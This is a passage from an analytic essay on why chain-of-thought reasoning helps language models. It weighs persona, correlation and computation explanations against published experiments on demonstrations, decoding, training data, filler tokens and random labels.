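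In the written-steps world, every author is right 70% of the time with steps and 50% without. It makes no difference who is writing.

An author z screens off style S from correctness C if, once we know the question q and the author, also knowing the style doesn't help us predict whether the answer is correct, so that p(C | q, z, S) = p(C | q, z). This holds in the careful-author world, where steps are only a sign of a careful author, and the persona account and the correlation account then describe the same effect. In the written-steps world the equation fails, and only the correlation account explains the gain.

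A prompt that elicits steps raises accuracy from 50% to 70% in both worlds. To tell them apart, we need separate evidence about the author:

| What the model has to go on | Careful-author world (% correct) | Written-steps world (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 70 | 70 |
| No steps | 50 | 50 |
| Steps, and a cue that the author is careless | 40 | 70 |
| No steps, and a cue that the author is careful | 80 | 50 |

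These figures assume that the cue leaves no doubt about whether the author is careful. A weaker cue would change accuracy less in the careful-author world and would still have no effect on it in the written-steps world.

In real text, worked steps probably go with correct answers both because careful people write more steps and because the steps help them catch mistakes. Steps don't seem to guarantee a model's accuracy, since the identities that Gupta and colleagues assigned could lower it even when the model showed its work.

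A defender of the persona account could avoid the distinction by defining the persona more narrowly, as "someone who has worked this question out". Once we know the author fits that description, style is, almost by definition, no further help in predicting whether the answer is correct. But the narrower definition removes most of the account's content, because the persona is no longer a kind of person whose reliability carries over from one question to the next.

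### Labels that go with better answers

Models can learn that a surface feature of a text goes with more accurate content. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case, a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. As in the author equation, the model has to infer the source, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make it more likely to produce Reddit text.

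In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) gave the model each document's source directly, by putting its web domain in front of the text for the first 90% of training. They left the domain out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without one. They then tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, without demonstrations. Before each question they put the address of either Fact Monster, a trivia site, or 4chan, a message board with a reputation for offensive content.

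| Address before the question | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

ARC and OpenBookQA consist mostly of school science questions. With 1,000 questions per task and a single training run, differences of a point or two mean little, but the 7-point gap between the two addresses on CommonsenseQA is harder to attribute to chance.

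The cue works only if the model has seen it paired with the right kind of text. When Gao and colleagues gave a conventionally trained model an invented address suited to each task, its average over ten tasks rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. The average for the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The words in the address may not matter much, since training with meaningless codes instead of addresses also worked. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly group documents from the same source.

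The model had to learn an association between a label and a kind of text, which is what the correlation account requires. But a web domain is close to an author's name, so the result fits the persona account equally well. The result also suggests that the trigger phrase is a different sort of cue, because the trivia address helped most on CommonsenseQA, where the phrase lowered accuracy in Kojima and colleagues' tests. However, the two studies used very different models.

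Other work on labels suggests limits to the comparison. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained labels, such as an address or a detailed quality score, made training faster, while coarse ones did not noticeably do so. "Contains reasoning" would be a rather coarse label, although a label that doesn't speed up training might still affect accuracy after a prompt. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), training with labels makes a model better at predicting text when the source is given, but worse at inferring the source from the text alone. A model trained without labels has to rely on style to do this. Some developers now add labels on purpose. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training documents begin with their content type, language, domain and source.

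### Rationales without a prompt

If reasoning text goes with correct answers, it should do so even when the prompt does nothing to elicit it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, came close to testing this. They gave base models plain questions, with no trigger phrase or demonstrations. Greedy decoding, the usual procedure, picks the most probable token at every step. Wang and Zhou instead started one continuation from each of the ten most probable first tokens and decoded greedily from there, which gave them ten answers to each question.

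In one problem, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses that cost $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60 without any steps. One of the other nine continuations worked out a full price of $80, subtracted a discount of $16 and gave the correct answer, $64.

Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in an answer as the average gap in probability between the two most likely candidates for each of the answer's tokens. Confidence was 0.029 for the greedy answer of $60 and 0.994 for the answer of 64 that followed a rationale. Over the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the most confident of the ten continuations contained a rationale 88% of the time. Using its answer gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding. Choosing the continuation with the highest overall probability gave 37%, so having ten continuations to choose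 from did not by itself improve accuracy.

On the full test set, the same method raised accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B, a smaller base model. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a phrase in the prompt that suggests a careful author. A defender of the persona account can reply that the first word of the answer is evidence about the author, since the "We" in "We can calculate" sounds more careful than a bare dollar sign.

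These figures support the correlation account only indirectly, because they link rationales to confidence and confidence to accuracy. A direct test would compare the accuracy of continuations with and without a rationale for the same questions. The confidence that follows a rationale may also have a simple cause. Once the text contains "80 - 16 = 64", 64 is the obvious number to finish the next sentence with, and after a wrong subtraction the wrong result would be nearly as obvious. This explanation fits the computation account at least as well as the correlation account.

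Wang and Zhou also found that the models usually ranked direct answers above rationales. They suggest that pretraining consists mostly of simpler questions, which people answer directly. Correct rationales were rarer on artificial tasks with more steps. When PaLM-2 Large had to track which side of a coin was up, their method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou connect this to how often such tasks appear in the training text, though four flips are also harder to track than two. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends the method to free-form answers and reports further improvements in models already tuned for reasoning.

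### The documents behind the reasoning

Another way to test the account is to look for the training documents that a model's reasoning depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much giving a document more weight in training would change the log-probability of an output, and used these estimates to rank 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models wrote out steps for the mathematical questions.

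For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The results of individual steps, such as 7 - 4 = 3, appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had little influence.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for finding it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. They repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such overlap. After looking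 at individual cases, they thought that some of the overlap came from how the steps were formatted, but most of it came from the procedure itself.

This is hard to reconcile with a version of the correlation account in which only style matters. If the model needed only a general association between reasoning and correctness, a worked chemistry solution should help about as much with a slope problem as a worked solution about slopes. Learning a procedure would also be consistent with the proposal in *Why think step by step?* (2023) that reasoning steps let a model link facts that rarely appear together in its training text.

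Ruis and colleagues found that StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents as its share of the training text would predict. People there explain and correct one another's answers, but the finding does not clearly support the correlation account, because a similar pattern held among the documents that most *lowered* the probability of the model's output. The study also measured influence on the probability of a rationale and its answer together, without checking whether the influential documents were correct. This matters because even a wrong homework attempt could teach a model the form of a solution.

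### Sentences that resemble correct answers

The published view closest to the correlation account is in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's *Text and Patterns* (2022). They argue that the patterns in a demonstration "trick" the model into "forming sentences that resemble correct answers", and that the patterns' main role may not be to teach the model how to solve the task. To test this, they changed one ingredient of the demonstrations at a time and measured how well a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM solved GSM8K problems.

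| Demonstrations | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|
| Answers without rationales | 10.1 |
| Ordinary rationales | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
| Wrong equations | 24.4 |
| Unusual word order | 23.2 |
| Sentences without equations | 21.5 |
| People and objects that don't match the question | 16.6 |
| Equations without sentences | 10.0 |

Demonstrations with wrong equations lowered the score by only 3 points, while demonstrations with equations but no sentences removed the whole gain. Both results fit the idea that the demonstrations mainly establish a style. However, the experiments changed only the demonstrations, and the model still wrote its own rationale for the new question. It could do the arithmetic correctly in that rationale, so the content of its steps may have mattered a great deal.

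The failure with bare equations has a similar explanation. One question asks how much a crocodile will grow in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4 years. When the prompt's examples contained ordinary rationales, the model worked out that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year and answered 26. When they contained bare equations, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104. Besides lacking the style of a worked solution, the second response omits the division by 4 that the correct answer depends on.

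Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used the unusual word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "With 5 toys, Shawn started". Little text on the web is written this way, so they could test whether the frequency of a style matters. On the correlation account, a rare style should be less strongly associated with correct answers, and accuracy did fall on all the tasks where they tried it. On date calculations it dropped from 45.2% to 30.8%, slightly below the score for demonstrations without rationales.

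But Yoda's grammar also changes the order of information. In one task, the model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, and it normally began by stating which sport the athlete plays. In Yoda's order, it had to name the sport first, writing "A baseball player" before "Bryce Harper". Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.3%. The loss of a useful intermediate step could explain that drop, even if the rarity of Yoda's grammar had no effect.

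The same task is the clearest exception to the finding about wrong equations. When the rationales in the demonstrations named the wrong sport, accuracy dropped to 46.0%, below the 71.1% that the model reached without rationales. The rationales were still written like careful explanations, so style alone can't have produced the correct answers.

### Questions unlike the training text

A model that reproduces associations from its training text should become less reliable on questions unlike that text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this by training language models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter of the string to the end. Together they turn ABCD into NOPQ and then into OPQN. The model had to write the intermediate string before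 its answer.

When the test problems used the same operations in the same combinations as the training data, every solution was entirely correct. With a new combination of familiar operations, 0.01% were correct. With an operation that was missing from the training data, none were.

When they made errors, the models had apparently fallen back on the nearest solution they had learned. In one test, the training data covered every pairing of the two operations except moving the first letter twice. The model's steps were always right, but its final answer almost never was. In another, the model had learned to change the letters and then move one, and was tested on the reverse order. Its answer was always right even though its steps were always wrong, because ABCD becomes OPQN in either order.

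Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected error for new questions:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average error on the training data, B is the largest possible error on one question, and n is the number of training examples. Δ measures how far the new questions differ from the training data, as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It doesn't involve written steps, so a model that answers directly would have the same kind of limit. It also gives only an upper limit, so a high limit on unfamiliar questions doesn't imply a large error.

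The experiments are more informative than the theorem, but they don't isolate the correlation account. They show that accuracy with steps collapses on unfamiliar problems, but measuring how much of the gain from steps disappears would also require the same models' accuracy without steps. Every training example also had both steps and a correct answer, so the models had no wrong answers or answers without steps for comparison. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that natural language is richer than their strings, though LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends after further training on the same kind of data.

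Familiarity also matters in large models. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 wrote out its steps on one simple task, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the correct output was as text. The paper attributes the results to a mix of memorization and genuine but error-prone reasoning. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models quickly pick up the structure of the rationales in a prompt but still rely heavily on what they learned in pretraining.

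The benefit of intermediate steps can depend on the training data even when that data contains no successful reasoning. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a model that learns to predict the solution of a regression problem directly and takes intermediate steps only at test time. Further steps can reduce the error, stop helping or increase the error, depending mainly on how varied the training tasks were. Where they reduce it, the reason can't be an association between steps and correct answers in the training data, because that data contained no steps. The setting is a simplified mathematical one, so the result shows only that such an association isn't always necessary.

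### Correlations that post-training creates

Reasoning models can learn the association from their own solutions as well as from web text. A developer can have a model write many solutions to questions with known answers, then discard those that end in a wrong answer and train the model on the rest. Reinforcement learning does something similar without a separate filtering stage, by making outputs with correct answers more probable.

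Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 attempts right when it writes steps and 300 of 1,000 right when it doesn't. Keeping only the correct attempts leaves 600 solutions with steps and 300 without. Solutions with steps now make up two-thirds of the examples instead of half, so training on them makes the model more likely to write steps. The training also teaches the model that a rationale in this format ends in a correct answer, which may not have been true of rationales on the web.

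Every answer in the filtered set is correct, including the 300 without steps, so steps no longer predict correctness within that set. They predict it only when the set is compared with the answers the filter removed, or with the less reliable text from pretraining. Reinforcement learning preserves this contrast more directly, because it also trains on the model's failed attempts and makes them less probable.

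A correct final answer doesn't establish that the reasoning was sound. A grading prompt in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) warns that a solution can contain a false step and still reach the correct answer. This was very rare in the correct GSM8K solutions that Wei and colleagues read, probably because it is hard to reach the right number by accident. They expected it to be more common on their commonsense tasks, some of which have only two possible answers. If a model reasons badly about yes-or-no questions and is right half the time by luck, half of its bad rationales will pass a check of the final answer.

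Some training methods don't require known answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), for example, uses Wang and Zhou's confidence measure in its method. Models tend to be more confident after a rationale, so training on confidence could favour rationales even if they don't make answers more accurate.

Post-training can therefore explain why a reasoning model writes long rationales, and why these usually lead to correct answers on the kinds of questions it practised. It doesn't explain why writing out steps helped in the first place. In the example, attempts with steps were already right twice as often before the filter removed anything. The filter passed that difference on to the next round of training, but something else must have caused it.

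## The computation account, on which the written steps do part of the work

If the computation account is right, the gain depends on what the rationale contains. A rationale that keeps the style but loses the useful content shouldn't help.

### What a network can do in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can work on many tokens at once, but it can use only the results of the layers below it. A network with 50 layers can therefore do at most 50 successive rounds of processing before it chooses the next token, however hard the question is.

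Writing a token gets around this limit. The network produces the token at its top layer, and the token then enters the bottom layer as input to the next pass. A result that took all 50 layers to compute is then available to the first layer of the next pass. After ten written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent operations is 11 times as long as in a single pass.

Suppose there are five cups in a row and a ball under cup 1. Someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 2. To answer immediately, the network must work out the combined effect of all the swaps internally. It can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs and then combining the pairs. Three rounds are enough for eight swaps, and each further round doubles that number. But the network's layers allow only a fixed number of rounds, and a long enough list will need more than that. A model that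 writes the ball's position after each swap (3, 4, 4, 2) needs only the last position and the next swap at every step, so a longer list takes more steps but not harder ones.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) formalized this idea. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites their work for the claim that written steps expand what a transformer can compute. For example, a transformer that writes one step per swap can track the ball through a list of any length, but one that answers at once cannot, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

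The theory is about inputs of unlimited length and what a network could compute with suitable weights. It doesn't show whether a trained model uses its steps in this way, or whether a problem as short as the juggler's is too long to solve in one pass.

### Facts that never appear together

Written steps could also help when a network has enough layers but has never seen the relevant facts together. Prystawski, Li and Goodman argue this in *Why think step by step?*, using the example of a question about the climate in France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has seen many times instead of one it has hardly seen.

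If *A* is the known fact, *C* the one in question and *B* the link between them, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

This holds when, once *B* is known, *A* gives no further information about *C*. Suppose all three are yes-or-no variables, *B* matches *A* 90% of the time, and *C* matches *B* 80% of the time. If *A* is "yes", the probability that *C* is "yes" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If a model's training data never included *A* and *C* together, its direct estimate may be no better than 50%.

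Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which only neighbours appear together in the training data. They assume a learner that fits the data but is pulled towards treating all values as equally likely. For pairs that are not neighbours, the learner's direct estimate is then uninformative. An estimate that goes through the intermediate variables has a smaller bias, and they call this difference the reasoning gap. In the example, a learner pulled a fifth of the way towards 50% would put the two links at 82% and 74% instead of 90% and 80%. Going through *B*, it would estimate 65%, which is closer to the true 74% than the direct estimate of 50%.

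They then trained small transformers from scratch on data from ten artificial networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Every training sample listed the values of some variables from one neighbourhood of the network. In each network, they picked 25 pairs of strongly related but non-adjacent variables and never included both members of a pair in the same sample. At test time, the model had to estimate the value of one member of a pair from the other, either directly or after writing the values of other variables.

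Estimates were more accurate when intermediate variables came first, and almost equally so whether the experimenters or the model chose the variables. Irrelevant variables in the same format did not help. For related pairs that did appear together in training, direct estimates were already almost perfect, so intermediate steps did not improve them.

The benefit depended on the structure of the training data. When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, so that variables appearing together had little influence on one another, the model didn't reliably learn links it could chain. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, writing steps gave little advantage over direct estimates, even though the withheld pairs still never appeared together. A model trained on neighbourhoods and allowed to write steps was accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all the variables,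 including the withheld pairs, and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well.

Like the correlation account, this is a claim about training text, but it doesn't involve authors or style. All the samples had the same format and came from the same procedure, so none had a more reliable source than the others. The useful intermediate variables also looked like the useless ones. They helped because their written values connected the known variable to the unknown one.

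The result fits the pattern across tasks. General knowledge questions often concern things that appeared together in a model's training data, while a new word problem combines familiar operations in an unfamiliar way. But the artificial worlds contained only yes-or-no facts, and Prystawski and colleagues consider their findings more relevant to trigger phrases than to demonstrations.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, separated learning a fact from training on examples that use it in reasoning. They invented 32 people and 32 relations, such as "assessor" and "trainer", which gave 1,024 facts. Every fact appeared in the training text as a single statement, but they kept some facts out of all the worked examples. Each test question required the model to follow two to four relations from one person to another, using at least one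 fact that appeared in no worked example.

Models trained on a mixture of single facts and worked examples did better on these questions than models trained on either alone. They could use a fact in a chain of reasoning without having seen it in a worked example, so they weren't just repeating remembered rationales. But accuracy fell as the experimenters kept more facts out of the worked examples. Four-relation questions also needed a larger share of single facts in the training mixture than shorter questions did, so more reasoning text was not always better. Huang and colleagues did not compare these results with direct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the written steps contributed.

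### Moving or removing the work in demonstrations

In 2022, Wei and colleagues ran three tests of what a rationale contributes. In the first, each demonstration gave the answer before the rationale. In the second, a row of dots replaced the rationale, with one dot for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. In the third, only the equation remained. Wei and colleagues report these scores for LaMDA 137B, in per cent correct:

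| Demonstrations | GSM8K | MAWPS (easier word problems) | Sports plausibility | Last letters of a name | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Rationale, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – | – |

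Placing the rationale after the answer removed almost all of the gain on every task in the table. On GSM8K, the much larger PaLM 540B also did about as well with this version as with no rationales. These models are long obsolete, but the comparison still matters because it changed only the position of the explanations, which could no longer help the model reach the answer.

This is a serious problem for the pure persona account, because eight demonstrations by someone who explains each answer carefully should suggest a careful author whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. It is also a problem for the mixed version, in which careful authors benefit from their steps. In the earlier worked example, the change of author alone added 21 of the 34 points, so part of the gain should have remained when the explanation was moved, but hardly any did in LaMDA's scores.

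A defender of the persona account could reply that an author who answers first and explains afterwards is a different kind of author, perhaps one who guesses and then justifies the guess. That is possible, but answer keys and exam guides often give the answer first too, and they are usually reliable. The reply also makes the persona depend on whether the reasoning comes before the answer, which brings the persona account close to the computation account.

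The correlation account explains the effect of order better, because it concerns steps that come before the answer. When the answer comes first, the model hasn't written any steps yet, so the association can't affect its answer. But the account then has to explain why an answer followed by a good explanation isn't also a sign of reliable text. The computation account needs no further assumption, since a model can't use steps it hasn't written yet.

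The result with dots is weaker evidence against the other two accounts, because a row of dots doesn't look like careful reasoning. It shows that extra tokens alone weren't enough in these models.

The equations separate style from content more clearly, because a bare equation has little of the style of a careful explanation. On SVAMP and ASDiv, two other sets of fairly simple problems, demonstrations with equations raised LaMDA's score from 29.5% to 35.1% and from 40.1% to 45.9%, respectively. Full rationales did only slightly better, at 36.7% and 46.6%, so equations alone brought most of the gain on problems where they were easy to write.

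On GSM8K, writing the equation alone didn't help, because the model had to translate the whole problem into one expression. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points and also getting the sum wrong. When it wrote a full rationale, it first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and then gave the correct total, 9.

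Wei and colleagues also varied the style of the rationales but kept the worked steps. LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with rationales written by two other people, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse version, compared with 6.5% without rationales. In another test, a program recalculated the equations in the model's own rationales and carried the corrected numbers forward. LaMDA's score on MAWPS rose from 57.9% to 69.3%, although the style of the text had not changed. The program also corrected the final number, so the gain mainly shows that many wrong answers came from arithmetic errors in otherwise usable steps.

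The model could also apply a procedure to inputs longer than its examples. The demonstrations for the last-letter task used two-word names, and PaLM 540B solved nearly all new two-word names. It also solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, but it failed on these longer names when given ordinary demonstrations.

### Changing the model's own rationale

A more direct test leaves the prompt alone and changes what the model has written. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its rationales short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue from there and asked for an answer.

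In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model first calculated 24% of 30% and chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its rationale, it went on to calculate 6%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%. The prompt still contained the original question with the correct figure, but the model continued with the altered one.

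The dependence scores below run from 0 to 1. They show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the experimenters cut or altered the rationale.

| Task | Correct without rationale (%) | Correct with rationale (%) | Dependence, rationale cut short | Dependence, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
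| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Answers depended most on the rationale in algebra, where it also improved accuracy most. On the easy science questions, the model usually gave the same answer regardless of changes to its rationale, so the answer was in effect determined beforehand. But dependence on the rationale didn't always come with a large gain in accuracy, since LogiQA had the second-highest dependence scores and its accuracy rose by only 1 point.

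Replacing the whole rationale with repeated dots brought no gain on any of the eight tasks. Rewording the rationale made little difference, even though the model that reworded it had not seen the question. So neither the number of tokens alone nor the exact wording explains the benefit.

Lanham and colleagues also mention the persona account in a footnote, the hypothesis that a rationale's style makes the model imitate a more cautious or thoughtful agent. They credit the idea to Andreas and write that Wei and colleagues found evidence against it, but they did not test it. Their results don't rule it out for every task. On TruthfulQA, for example, the model gained 4 points from rationales, even though its answers depended rather little on them.

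Model size affected the results as the computation account predicts. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, the answer was more likely to be the same with and without steps when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A network that can already do the sum in one pass has less need of intermediate results.

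Tests of this kind have a weakness, because rationales usually end by stating the answer. If the model merely copies that last number, altering the rationale can change the answer even though the model ignores the other steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines this problem with GSM8K solutions. The experimenters deleted the closing sentence that gives the answer in one version, and in another they kept the correct steps but made that sentence state a wrong answer. Copying can't fully explain the television example, though, because the model calculated the 6% itself from the inserted figure.

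Researchers have also looked inside networks to see when the answer appears. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes on multi-step arithmetic and found that the value of each variable became readable only a few tokens before the model wrote it, as we would expect if the model computes its results as it writes. But Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boppana and others in which the final answer was readable in the network long before the rationale revealed it. The written steps therefore help compute the answer in some cases but not in others.

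### Filler tokens in recent models

Some models can now use meaningless tokens, although early experiments with dots suggested that models couldn't. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that extra tokens such as full stops or line breaks could raise accuracy on MMLU and ARC, mostly in small models. The best kind of token varied by model, and large numbers of padding tokens severely harmed most models' performance.

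Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning and put the same filler, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi, before every answer. Many models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but they still did worse than with ordinary written steps.

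Filler gives a network more positions to compute at in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of operations. The tokens are the same for every question, so no result can pass from the top layer back to the bottom through them. In the cup problem, the network could hold partial combinations of swaps at the positions of a row of dots, but the dots themselves couldn't record where the ball was. So if filler doesn't help, that isn't evidence against the computation account, and if it does, that shows a network can do some useful work without writing it down.

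Even when filler helps, the reason may not be extra computation. For Qwen3-235B, an open model, the types of filler that helped most with ten examples in the prompt did harm with none, and vice versa. When Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from receiving information about the question, the improvement on multiplication without examples remained. The model can't have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler may have helped by shifting the model's attention or changing the positions of other tokens.

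Other evidence suggests that models do work on the question while processing filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler between the question and the answer helped open models with tasks such as adding two recalled numbers, but filler before the question did not. *Think Fast* (2026) tested recent frontier models on a broader collection of benchmarks and found that up to 1,000 filler numbers had no overall effect. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately, which suggests that they benefit more from rereading useful content than from filler.

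Developers can also train a model to use tokens that carry information but mean nothing to a reader. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes abstract tokens that replace ordinary language in the model's reasoning trace. These tokens don't resemble a careful person's writing or the worked solutions on the web, so if they improve a model's answers, neither imitation nor an association with human reasoning text can easily explain the improvement.

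### Where written steps fail

Written steps can help only if the model carries them out accurately enough. If each step is right 95% of the time and the model never corrects an error, ten steps will all be right only about 60% of the time. A direct guess may do better, particularly on a question that needs no intermediate result. Wei and colleagues found that on CommonsenseQA, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's score only from 78.1% to 79.9% and lowered GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%.

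Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse how errors grow in a simplified model that learns to improve its solution to a regression problem step by step. With enough training examples of good steps, the model can continue correctly for more steps than it saw in training. With too few, errors grow in one of two ways. If later steps leave earlier errors uncorrected, the errors accumulate and the average squared error grows quadratically. If each step magnifies earlier errors, the average squared error grows exponentially. When the problems provide little data, more training on steps can make long reasoning worse before making it better.

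Language models' steps are also unreliable in another way. In a 2024 study by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, in which a shift of three turns DOG into GRJ. It did much better when the correct output was likely text, even though it can decode one letter at a time by the same procedure whether the output is likely or not. A complete explanation of GPT-4's accuracy therefore has to include the probabilities it assigns to text as well as the computation done in the steps.

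## What happens when the examples contain wrong answers

If a prompt can make a model imitate a more reliable author, another prompt should be able to make it imitate a less reliable one. Researchers can test this by showing the model example questions with answers but no reasoning, and making some of the answers wrong. The model then has to answer a new question immediately, so written steps can't affect the result.

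### What each account predicts

On the persona account, a wrong answer in the prompt is evidence that the author is unreliable. Suppose a reliable author gets 5% of answers wrong and an unreliable one gets 60% wrong, and the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the author is reliable. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the author is unreliable by 60/5, or 12.

| Wrong answers in the prompt | Probability that the author is unreliable (%) | Probability that the next answer is wrong (%) |
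|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 59 | 38 |
| 3 | 95 | 57 |

The last column can't rise above 60%, the unreliable author's error rate. Correct answers are weaker evidence than wrong ones. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the author is the reliable one by 95/40, or about 2.4, so it takes about three to cancel a wrong answer.

This can happen only if the model detects that the answers are wrong and treats the next answer as coming from the same author. If it does both, it should also make errors on questions unrelated to those in the prompt.

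The correlation account predicts that wrong answers in the examples will have little effect. It links correct answers to text that looks like reasoning, and a bare "12" looks as much like reasoning as a bare "11". Swapping one for the other should matter only if the style of the text also changes. A broader version of the account could add that wrong answers in the training text often follow other wrong answers. But the most likely reason they cluster is that the same people wrote them, so this version would make much the same predictions as the persona account. The computation account predicts no effect unless the new question depends on the earlier answers.

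### Random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind found almost no effect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or choosing among several answers, to models with up to 175 billion parameters. They then replaced the correct answers in the examples with ones picked at random from the possible answers. Across 26 datasets, scores for nearly all the models fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice.

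Demonstrations with only wrong labels still worked better than no demonstrations. The largest drop Min and colleagues highlight was nearly 10 points, for the 6-billion-parameter base model GPT-J on classification. Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The demonstrations apparently helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text and labels to expect.

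This appears to be evidence against the persona account. In a task with two labels, about eight of 16 random labels will be wrong. With the figures in the worked example, eight wrong answers and eight correct ones multiply the odds that the author is unreliable by more than 400,000, so if the account is right, the model should lose most of its accuracy.

A model can't infer anything from a wrong label if it can't tell that the label is wrong. Min and colleagues note that several of their models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Wrong labels couldn't lower these models' accuracy much, and the models probably had little ability to notice errors.

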